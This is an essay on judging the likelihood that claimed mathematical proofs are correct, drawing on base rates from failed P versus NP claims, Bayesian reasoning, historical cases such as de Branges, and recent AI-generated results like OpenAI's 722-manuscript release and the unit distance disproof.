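It is hard to estimate how often established specialists' claimed proofs are correct. Specialists should do better than outsiders, because they know which approaches can't work and have colleagues who will read a draft. But when a colleague finds a fatal error in a draft, nobody else hears of it, so the public record leaves out those failures. Some flawed proofs still get past this first check, including Deolalikar's manuscript and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles announced in 1993. Wiles's proof took more than a year to repair, and whether it counts as a success depends on whether one judges the 1993 manuscript or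 the eventual proof.

Claims published in journals are another possible class, but one to use with some care, because at least sixteen of the claims on Woeginger's list appeared in journals or conference proceedings. One author received a certificate of merit from the conference that printed his claimed proof of P = NP. In 2003 the journal *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published an article by N. C. A. da Costa and F. A. Doria claiming that P ≠ NP can't be proved from the usual axioms of set theory. The logician Andreas Blass, who reviewed it for the American Mathematical Society, found an error in the proof.

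No published claim on the list has settled the question. If there were exactly sixteen published claims, Laplace's rule would give a base rate of 1/18, or 5.6 percent, with an upper limit of 17 percent. That base rate is several times the estimate for the whole list only because there are fewer published claims. They failed as uniformly as the others, so the higher estimate is not evidence that published claims are more likely to be correct.

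Ordinary published papers prove less famous theorems, and their readers mostly trust them. We know from mathematicians' stories that some of these papers contain mistakes, but we can't get a rate from stories or from counting published corrections. The share of papers that receive a correction is roughly the share that contain an error multiplied by the chance that somebody finds and reports it. As a hypothetical example, if 1 paper in 100 receives a correction and readers find and report one error in five, then 5 papers in 100 contain an error. If readers find and report only one in twenty, then 20 papers in 100 do.

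A count of incorrect proofs can miss errors that take years to find. A count made in 1997 would have listed the 1991 theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky as correct, because Simpson's counterexample didn't appear until 1998. To measure the error rate properly, someone would have to check a random sample of papers in full, including the results they borrow from other papers, and decide how to count faulty proofs that are easily fixed, like the one in Adams's lectures.

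### AI results and their missing failures

Until recently, a reader could guess a lot about a claimed proof from who sent it. AI systems have made that harder, and the companies that run them have reported the systems' successes more fully than their failures.

The first large claims came in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report reposted by SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers in existing papers. All ten claims to have solved an open problem were therefore wrong, although the proofs in the old papers may be correct. The ten claims are closer to one failure than ten, because a single misunderstanding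 produced them all.

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The result was new, and The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling it a "spectacular solution". In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

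First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, avoids this difficulty. Mathematicians set ten research-level problems they had already solved, so the number of attempts was fixed before anyone saw the submissions. OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and conceded that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Ten problems is a small sample, however. Under Laplace's rule, each additional correct proof raises the estimated success rate by about 8 percentage points, and even if all ten were correct, a true rate of 75 percent would still be quite possible.

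### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a group of manuscripts can contain a main result together with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs, so the manuscripts are not 722 independent claims. An alternative proof gives more reason to believe a theorem, but if a lemma is false, the proofs of all the consequences drawn from it fail.

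OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the faults were in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in frontier research. The mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University was more critical, writing in an article republished by ACS (2026) that some of the amended papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their results, and that OpenAI had not vetted them sufficiently.

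Together, the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of 722, or 2.4 percent. The other 97.6 percent may also include faulty manuscripts. An estimate of how many depends on the detection probability, the chance that the scrutiny so far would have found an error if there were one. If the first day's readers caught half of the faulty manuscripts, about 34 were faulty, or 5 percent. If they caught a tenth, about 170 were faulty, or 24 percent. The second assumption seems more plausible for a single day and 722 technical papers, but nobody measured the detection probability.

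OpenAI says about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. Lee puts the number of Lean proofs at 300, which is 42 percent of the 722 manuscripts, not of the 372 groups, so the percentage may describe manuscripts. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was more worried about the proofs that had no Lean version. According to the news site Infobae, he told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is one expert's forecast, and "most" could mean 60 percent or 95, but even 60 percent is about seventy times the base rate from Woeginger's list.

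Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve. The failures put the successes in proportion, since 372 groups out of 4,000 problems is about 9 percent, and they also bear on how far to trust the published proofs. Suppose the model answered all 4,000 problems, 300 of them correctly, and OpenAI's checks let through every correct answer and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Then 74 wrong answers would be published alongside the 300, and a published answer would have an 80 percent chance of being correct. If the checks let through only 1 wrong answer in 1,000, the chance would be 99 percent. (All the figures in this example except the 4,000 are invented, and fewer wrong answers would get through if the model reported failure on some problems instead of submitting bad proofs.) Without knowing how the attempts failed, an outsider can't tell which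 case is closer to the truth.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians were right, success on those questions is weaker evidence of how likely the model is to solve a problem someone else has chosen.

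### What the sender's name is worth

Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Lee's said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected a paper on one of his favourite problems because he couldn't understand it. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Unless ChatGPT could also identify a faulty step, readers should give that verdict very little weight, because its reliability in judging proofs is unknown.

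Bauerschmidt was consistent in treating the same text differently depending on who sent it. Perhaps 1 in 100 claimed proofs in unreadable manuscripts from strangers is correct, whereas an informed mathematician expects most claimed proofs from OpenAI to be correct. Learning that a manuscript came from OpenAI rather than a stranger therefore raises the probability that it is correct from about 1% to more than 50%, and few readers could learn that much from ten minutes with the text.

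The 1 percent rate for strangers' proofs rests on a count that ended in 2016, and may be a poor guide to the manuscripts mathematicians receive in 2026. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release of the model, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Suppose that one stranger's manuscript in ten comes from a system whose proofs are correct 60 percent of the time, and that the rest are still correct 1 percent of the time. The base rate for strangers is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 1, or 6.9 percent, and a mathematician who still assumed 1 percent would underestimate it by a factor of about seven. The rate could also fall if strangers send many plausible but worthless proofs, which weaker systems can produce just as easily.

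### Claims that are still waiting

Some claimed proofs have not yet been confirmed or refuted. The best known is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026 with a Lean version of the proof. It claims that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a smoothly moving fluid can in finite time develop a singularity, a point at which the motion breaks down.

Much of the press has treated the Navier–Stokes problem as solved, as in Quanta Magazine's headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But in early October, Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, considered the problem "apparently" solved, with the proof still to be analysed and verified, and that its rules call for a long deliberation. Lee counts the Navier–Stokes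 formalisation among past examples of trouble with formal proofs written by AI, while mathematicians told NPR that they thought the manuscript was technically correct. It is reasonable to think the proof is probably right, but it should not yet be counted as either correct or incorrect in a tally of claimed proofs.

Leaving out undecided claims barely distorts the figure from Woeginger's list. Most of its entries had been public for years, and though experts never answered some of them, it would be surprising if several turned out to be correct. The success rate for the October release, however, depends almost entirely on how the undecided manuscripts are counted. If they count as failures, it is close to zero apart from the formalised manuscripts, and if they count as successes, it is almost 98 percent.

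A random sample would narrow this down faster than waiting for volunteers, who will naturally go to the famous problems first. If experts drew 50 of the unformalised manuscripts by lot, checked each to the end and found 45 correct, the true share would probably lie between about 78 and 97 percent. That would be a measured base rate for a new kind of author. For now, the available figures are of very uneven quality:

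| Reference class | Count | Estimated share correct | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about P versus NP, to September 2016 | 0 accepted of 116 | About 0.85%, with an upper limit near 2.6% | The problem is still open; authors repeat; readers supplied many of the links |
| Those P versus NP claims that appeared in journals or proceedings | 0 accepted of at least 16 | About 5.6% or less, with an upper limit near 17% | Very few cases, so the prior assumption dominates |
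| Big results from unlikely sources | None | At most 5% | A judgement without data |
| Famous problems, established specialists | Individual cases only | Probably higher than for strangers; no reliable figure | Private failures stay private |
| Ordinary published papers | Anecdotes and corrections | No reliable figure | Only errors that someone finds and reports are visible |
| GPT-5's Erdős claims, October 2025 | 0 new solutions of 10 | Too dependent on one another for an estimate | One misunderstanding caused all ten failures |
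| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised of 722 in about a day | More than half correct or fixable, on Sutherland's forecast | The company chose what to publish; most checking is unfinished; manuscripts depend on one another |

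## What earlier failed attempts are evidence of

Woeginger's list gives a low base rate for correct proofs because it contains so many failures. Each failure may be evidence that the problem is hard, that a particular method doesn't work, or that a particular author is unreliable. People who dismiss a new manuscript by pointing to the old ones often don't distinguish between these conclusions.

If a problem is hard, every claim to have solved it is less likely to be correct, whoever wrote it. If a method can't work, every claim that relies on it fails, regardless of the author, but this doesn't count against claims that use other methods. If an author is unreliable, all of that author's claims are less likely to be correct, including those about other problems, but other people's claims are unaffected.

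*Debunking Proofs* gives an example of a failed method. A man sent the blogger a paper that he thought might prove P ≠ NP. The paper was about Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Nobody knows how to find them quickly. The blogger replied that everything in the paper applied equally to Eulerian cycles, which are round trips that use every link exactly once and have a fast test. The same objection defeats any argument that merely asserts that a computer would have to go through all the possibilities. It provides no evidence that P ≠ NP is hard to prove by other means, and almost none against the author, who had claimed little and accepted the objection.

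Lipton describes a subtler trap, which he calls "bait-and-switch". Someone might try to prove that a string of bits x is hard to compute by measuring how close a program has come to x at each stage. But adding a random string y to x bit by bit gives a string z that is also random. A program could compute y in one part and z in another, and neither would seem related to x until the last step, when adding them gives x. Lipton thinks this defeats any argument based on measuring progress, so if a hundred people tried that argument, they would all fail for the same reason.

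### A run of failures

Laplace's rule, which gave 1/118 for the claims about P versus NP, comes from a short calculation. Let p be the unknown chance that an attempt succeeds, and treat all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over p, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

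The first integral is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second is 1/(n + 1), so their ratio is 1/(n + 2). This estimate starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3 after one failure and to 1/12 after ten. Once it reaches 1/118, another failure barely changes it.

The n in this formula counts independent attempts. Suppose the 116 claims used only five distinct ideas (an invented figure), which different people kept rediscovering. Once an idea has failed for a reason that applies to everyone who tries it, repeating it adds no evidence, so n is 5 and the formula gives 1/7, or about 14 percent.

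The higher figure, 1/7, is the chance that a sixth idea works, and the next manuscript probably doesn't contain a sixth idea. If one manuscript in twenty does, the chance for the next one is 1/20 × 1/7, or 0.7 percent, which is close to 1/118. So a reader should stay near the low figure unless they can tell that the idea is new. In that case they may start much higher, though a good idea can still come with a bad proof. With only five independent failures, the starting assumption also matters a great deal. Adding half a success and half a failure to the record, rather than one of each, gives 1/12 instead of 1/7.

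### Who failed, and what they knew

*Debunking Proofs* also suggests that any paper claiming P ≠ NP would have to begin by explaining how it gets around the known barriers. A barrier is a theorem showing that a class of arguments can't settle the question. The best known is the "natural proofs" barrier. Roughly, if modern cryptography is secure, nobody can prove P ≠ NP by finding an easily recognised property that most functions have and all easily computed ones lack.

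An author who has never heard of the barriers will probably run into one, even if present methods could solve the problem. Suppose that if a problem is within reach of present methods, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it and an informed specialist has a 1 in 5 chance (both figures are invented). A hundred independent outsiders would then all fail about 90 percent of the time even with the problem within reach, so their failures barely lower the odds that it is. Ten independent specialists would all fail only about 11 percent of the time, so their failures divide those odds by about nine.

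This is why a long list of naive attempts is weak evidence about a specialist with a new method. Such lists contain mostly naive attempts because a specialist who gets stuck usually knows it and publishes nothing. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger 2026) is an exception. Senger worked on the problem mostly between 2015 and 2021, got stuck, and released his notes only when an AI result had revived interest in the problem.

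### Open problems and solved ones

As with P versus NP, every attempt on an open problem has failed, so the lack of successes can't show which problem is about to be solved. The number of failed attempts and the ability of the people who made them can still distinguish one problem from another.

The solved problems also had only failed proofs until someone solved them. Suppose 100 famous problems each attract 20 claimed proofs in a decade, and 10 of the problems are solved. Then 10 of the 2,000 claims were correct, or 0.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the 90 open problems would find no correct claims, while someone who looked only at the 10 solved ones would find 10 in 200. A fair estimate uses all 100 problems. That estimate is still low, so the selection effect is no reason to expect a given manuscript to be correct, but it is a reason not to assume that every future proof of an open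 problem will fail.

Attempts to prove a statement may also have failed because the statement is false. In 2020 Lipton wondered whether most people had guessed the wrong answer to P versus NP, and remarked that many conjectures were settled once someone worked in the right direction. Still, failed attempts are weak evidence that a statement is false. Suppose a mathematician is 90 percent sure of a conjecture and thinks that, if true, it had a 20 percent chance of being proved by now. The lack of a proof should lower his confidence to about 88 percent. The lack of a counterexample would raise it again, but only if people had seriously looked for one.

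### The case of Louis de Branges

Louis de Branges, a mathematician at Purdue University, is the usual warning against judging a proof by its author's record. He had announced mistaken results before. In 1964, for example, he claimed to have settled a well-known question about linear operators, but his proof was wrong. In 1984 he claimed the Bieberbach conjecture, which was then 68 years old. It concerns functions on the unit disc of the form

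f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value twice, and states that the size of aₙ is at most n. Many mathematicians were sceptical of his proof, and some experts at the time were trying to disprove the conjecture. The proof was correct.

De Branges found readers partly by luck. According to Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem*, few people had given his proof serious attention when the lectures that settled the matter were arranged. But he was due to spend April, May and June in the Soviet Union under an exchange between the American and Soviet academies. He had proved a stronger conjecture by I. M. Milin, who was in Leningrad, so a seminar could be arranged for Milin and his students.

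De Branges described the checking in his paper *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*. For three weeks before de Branges arrived, E. G. Emel'ianov prepared the seminar by presenting his earlier, 1982 version of part of the theory. Emel'ianov was the first to confirm the proof. He also found a variant that didn't require the functional analysis behind the original, and Milin and A. Z. Grinshpan accepted that variant. De Branges then worked with the seminar's leader, G. V. Kuz'mina, to consolidate the written reports. FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985), who published their own simplified proof, mention that a distillation by the Leningrad mathematicians was circulating.

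De Branges's earlier mistakes were evidence against his proof. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 10 correct proofs of this kind comes from someone who has announced a false result before, compared with 3 in 10 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, which lowers a proof's chance of being correct from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. That may be low enough for a busy reader to wait for someone else to check the proof, but it isn't close to a refutation. An author's record is also evidence only about the steps that nobody else has checked. Once Emel'ianov had worked through the argument and rebuilt it in simpler terms, de Branges's 1964 mistake hardly mattered.

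De Branges's later claims about the Riemann hypothesis were received differently. By the time he posted a proof in 2004, he had already attempted one several times, according to ScienceBlog's *Mathematician claims proof for Riemann hypothesis*. In the London Review of Books' *The strange case of Louis de Branges*, the writer Karl Sabbagh reported speaking to about twenty of the mathematicians most likely to prove the hypothesis. He wrote that if any of them had been close, the others would have been eager to see the work, but they made an exception for de Branges. A passage on the London Review of Books' *Karl Sabbagh* page adds that there was no evidence any mathematician had read the 2004 paper, and that the profession thought de Branges's work in this area "can be safely ignored". Sabbagh worried that nobody would investigate a possible solution because nobody liked its author.

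Louis de Branges's repeated claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, unlike his popularity, are evidence about whether his proof is correct. They don't cancel his 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which showed that he could prove a very hard theorem when others doubted him. But they do show that his confidence was a poor guide to whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked. If someone announces a proof every few years whether or not he has one, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and readers are left with the base rate for the problem.

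There was also evidence against de Branges's method. Elwes (2008), in *Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that one of the sceptics, his former doctoral student Xian-Jin Li, had co-authored a paper with counterexamples to his approach. If the 2004 proof depended on the same approach, it failed no matter who wrote it. This is a much better reason to reject the proof than its author's history, but somebody has to read enough of the new paper to see whether it uses that approach. The number theorist Bryan Birch, reviewing Sabbagh's book on the Riemann hypothesis, judged de Branges by his published work on the problem and thought it didn't justify the attention he received.

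### How the unit distance conjecture fell

For 80 years, the unit distance conjecture appeared to have a formidable record of failed attempts. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs. In 1946 Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid does slightly better than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

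In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1, where ε is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and each of the nine authors added comments. The ε in their version is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive ε refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin soon raised it to about 0.014.

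Noga Alon believed it was fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Someone who counted each of them as a failed attempt in the formula for a run of failures would have given the next attempt almost no chance. But Thomas Bloom pointed out that most of the effort had probably gone into proving the conjecture, because Erdős consistently believed it. Those attempts had to fail because the conjecture is false, so they didn't show how hard it was to disprove.

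Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance conjecture, and it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. The conjecture would have implied a related one about how many different distances n points must determine, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved, and he expected the unit distance conjecture to follow in time. He now measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He thinks the hint "look for a counterexample" should count for more than one bit of information when hardly anyone expects a counterexample, even though there are only two options. In the usual measure of information, it is worth about 4.3 bits to someone who gives the conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false.

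A few people tried to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions. The degree of a number field is the number of dimensions in which its whole numbers form a lattice. He worked with fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" and made no progress.

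Sawin explains why the successful construction was easy to miss. Erdős's grid consists of the whole numbers of one field of degree 2, inside a region that grows. The natural generalisation is to fix a different field and let the region grow, but this gives Erdős's bound again for every field. Nothing in the calculation suggests that a sequence of fields would help. The OpenAI model kept the region fixed and let the degree grow, using sequences of fields that number theorists had known about for decades. A mathematician who had tried the natural generalisation would have had sound evidence against that method, and could easily have taken it as evidence against number fields in general.

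Bloom lists four conditions that one person had to meet to find the construction: spend serious time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, then one in 10,000 would meet all four. There would be about a 90 percent chance that a thousand mathematicians would all miss the construction.

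Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if the experts who studied the AI's proof had met a month earlier and spent a similar amount of time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. They had no particular reason to meet. If she is right, the earlier failures were mostly evidence of where people had directed their attention. But she made this judgement after the proof was found, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

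### What human failures imply for AI systems

The Jacobian conjecture was refuted two months later in a similar way. It dates from 1939 and concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to refute it in three dimensions on 19 July 2026. Gao's own construction gives counterexamples in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

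Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone might have found the counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z, which factors as x(1 + xy + x²z). A coordinate of a polynomial map with a polynomial inverse never factors, so he would have a counterexample if he could find two more coordinates that made the determinant constant. He made the simplest choice at each step and, using only elementary algebra, arrived at a determinant of −1/9.

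Eighty-seven years of failure had therefore not shown that the problem needed deep mathematics. But van den Essen had hints that nobody had before July. He knew that a counterexample existed in three dimensions, and a former student had pointed out that one coordinate of Alpöge's map factors. Even with these hints, he assumed that a counterexample with the even simpler coordinate x + x²y was too much to hope for, and then found that a small change to his map produced one.

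Human failures are evidence about an AI system to the extent that it would fail for the same reasons. If people failed because they believed the wrong answer, didn't know a distant field, or gave up on a calculation that looked endless, a system that has broad knowledge and can carry out longer calculations may succeed. Arul Shankar noticed that a large majority of the OpenAI model's recorded reasoning went into constructing a counterexample. If a problem needs a major new idea, human failures may be better evidence that the system would fail too. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

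*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some evidence that the unit distance result was not a fluke of one model. It describes a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem without internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward through 15 rounds, and its draft reached the same central construction. But the experimenters chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so this doesn't show how the system would do on a problem they chose without knowing the answer.

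Solving one problem can also make earlier failures on neighbouring problems less informative, since the people who failed lacked the new technique. Within a week of the unit distance result, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. But Sawin found serious obstacles to using the technique on the number of different distances, or on unit distances in three dimensions.

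A large number of AI attempts makes it more likely that a problem will be solved, but not that a given manuscript is correct. Suppose each run of a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem. With 3,000 independent runs, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if every run ends in a claimed proof and nobody filters them, a proof picked at random still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. Runs of the same model are also not independent. If they share a blind spot, 3,000 runs may produce no more distinct ideas than a handful of people would.

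## What a short reading and the lack of a refutation show

A reader can look up a base rate and an author's record without opening the manuscript. Reading the text for ten minutes, or waiting to see whether anybody finds an error, can add to that evidence. Either can greatly change the odds that the proof is correct, though neither is a check of the proof.

### Aaronson's ten signs

Aaronson granted that an author's name affects how much attention a claim gets, but he saw the danger of elitism and limited his ten signs to what a reader can find in the text. Five of them suggest that the author doesn't know the field. Such an author may not use TeX, the typesetting system that nearly all mathematicians use, or may misunderstand the question or ignore previous work. He may also dwell on the deep philosophical implications of his result, or spend pages on standard definitions, such as that of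 3-SAT, which someone who had really proved P ≠ NP would expect his readers to know.

Two more signs suggest that a paper lacks a new idea. The first is that it goes straight into technicalities. Aaronson reasons that if manipulating formulas and applying standard reductions could solve a famous problem, somebody would almost certainly have solved it that way already. The second is that the author claims a proof in the abstract but by the conclusion says only that the method "seems to work" in the cases tried.

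The last three signs suggest that the methods are too weak for the problem. The argument would prove too much, it conflicts with a known impossibility result, or the techniques seem too feeble. Aaronson illustrates the last of these with a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and announces that you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs and can't immediately disprove the claim, but you are more likely in Chinatown. He calls this test the hardest to apply but often the decisive one.

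Some signs are much stronger than others. A paper that contradicts a theorem is wrong, provided the reader has understood both correctly. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do, and the result later let him reject a paper or two without reading them. Most of the other signs only make it less likely that a claimed proof is correct.

### What the TeX test is worth

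Aaronson says the TeX test alone catches at least 60 percent of wrong breakthroughs. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the share of correct breakthroughs whose authors don't use TeX. He gives no figure, but he names David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, as exceptions. The first commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes.

If we assume that 2 percent of correct breakthroughs come from authors who don't use TeX, then not using it is 0.6/0.02 = 30 times as probable in a wrong paper as in a correct one. A reader who starts with a 5 percent probability that the paper is correct, or odds of 1 to 19, moves to odds of 1 to 570, which is about 0.2 percent. If the true share were 5 percent, the ratio would be 12 and the result 0.4 percent, so the guess of 2 percent makes little practical difference.

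The starting figure matters more. Most people who don't use TeX are unlikely sources, and the 5 percent already accounts for that. Suppose that among papers from unlikely sources, 60 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the correct ones are not written in TeX. The ratio is then only 3, and the chance that the paper is correct falls from 5 percent to 1.7 percent.

Several signs of ignorance in one paper may also not be independent evidence against it. When a commenter asked why the TeX test works, Aaronson speculated that people who can't be bothered to learn a subject's tools and conventions are often those who can't be bothered to learn the subject. If that is right, the five signs largely share one cause, and their likelihood ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied. Multiplying five ratios of 30 would give odds of about 24 million to 1 against the paper, which no ten-minute reading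 can justify.

A paper written in TeX is slightly more likely to be correct. Under the original assumptions, 98 percent of correct papers and 40 percent of wrong ones use TeX. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2.45, which raises the probability that the paper is correct from 5 percent to 11 percent.

Some readers disliked judging proofs this way at all. One of Aaronson's commenters objected that the mathematician Hermann Grassmann and the logician Gottlob Frege would have failed any test of conventional form. A commenter on *Debunking Proofs* pointed out that respected referees had dismissed Galois's early writings as incomprehensible. These are good reasons not to treat a sign of error as a refutation, and Aaronson doesn't treat it as one. He says a paper can fail one or more of his ten tests and still be right, or pass them all and still be wrong. He adds that at some point the only option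 left may be to tell a graduate student to read it.

### The dispute over "PRIMES is in P"

In the 2002 paper "PRIMES is in P", Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena of Kanpur gave a fast test for prime numbers. The paper is correct, so we can use it to check whether the signs of a wrong proof also appear in a real breakthrough. One of Aaronson's commenters said that the graph isomorphism preprint lacked a new idea, didn't build properly on earlier work and used weak techniques. Another replied that "PRIMES is in P" failed the same three tests.

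The test in the paper starts from the old fact that a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides every coefficient of (x + 1)ⁿ except the first and last. For n = 5, the middle coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5. For n = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not divisible by 4. Computing every coefficient takes far too long when n has hundreds of digits. Random spot checks are fast but leave a small chance of error. The three authors proved that a modest, fixed collection of shorter checks always gives the right answer.

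Aaronson recalled seeing a big new idea in the paper when he first read it. He also saw why others might have missed it, since people had only recently begun to think seriously about removing randomness from tests of this kind. He noted, too, that the proof used substantial results from number theory. Another commenter granted that most of the techniques came from a first graduate course in algebra, but found the writing clear and the authors in command of their material. A third pointed out that Agrawal had published a related randomised test with Somenath Biswas a couple of years earlier. This last point relies on the author's record, a kind of evidence Aaronson had meant to leave out.

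Two informed people could therefore apply the same three tests to the same paper and disagree about the result. "The techniques seem too weak" has no single likelihood ratio, because it depends on who is judging and on how far the problem seems to be from a solution. Aaronson thought that the problem of recognising primes was already very close to being proved to be in P, so he was ready to believe that simple tools would be enough. But everyone in this discussion already knew that the paper was correct, so they may remember their first impressions of it as better than they were.

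Aaronson did commit himself in advance on Deolalikar's manuscript, with his $200,000 pledge. He later published more specific reasons for doubting it. Deolalikar relied on descriptive complexity, which classifies problems by the logical language needed to state them, and Aaronson correctly guessed that Deolalikar had misapplied that field's description of P. Aaronson said experience had shown how easily people fool themselves with these methods, but when the complexity theorist Paul Beame asked which experience, Aaronson could recall one failed attempt from the late 1990s and perhaps another. Albert Atserias, who works with these methods, called this warning sign unfair to the area. Aaronson agreed that it was unfair in the way that profiling is, but maintained that the odds still looked poor when it appeared with other signs. A sign drawn from one or two cases deserves a likelihood ratio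 much closer to 1 than the TeX test does.

A slightly longer reading gave better evidence. In *P NP buzz*, Urquhart (2010) estimated on 11 August that at least 75 percent of the manuscript was general remarks or known material. The part that was supposed to prove P ≠ NP was far from rigorous, and a crucial proposition in it had no proof. Noticing that a proof is missing takes much less time than finding a mistake in one.

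### Why good style now says less

Language models can produce TeX, a suitable list of references and confident mathematical prose for anyone who asks. Suppose that this lowers the share of wrong papers without TeX from 60 percent to 5, while the share of correct papers without it stays at 2 percent. The likelihood ratio then drops from 30 to 2.5, and a paper without TeX falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent instead of 0.2. (These shares are assumptions too.)

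The best measurements concern scientific writing in general. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 in three repositories, including one that covers mathematics. They estimated from the wording of the abstracts which authors had used a language model. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and took later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a model, but with a lower chance among papers written with one. The same reversal appeared in the referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

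Kusumegi and colleagues' result shows that a sign of quality can reverse when the way people write changes, but they don't claim to have shown what causes the reversal. They concede that their method misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. Their data also end before the stronger models of 2025 and 2026, and sentence length is very different from the validity of a proof.

Mathematicians have described the same change in their own field. Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, "But AI has broken that signal." The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports that he finds flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface but contain subtle errors that, once found, turn out to be stupid ones no human would make. If so, experience of where people usually go wrong, which helped Aaronson judge Deolalikar's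 proof, is less useful for judging a machine's.

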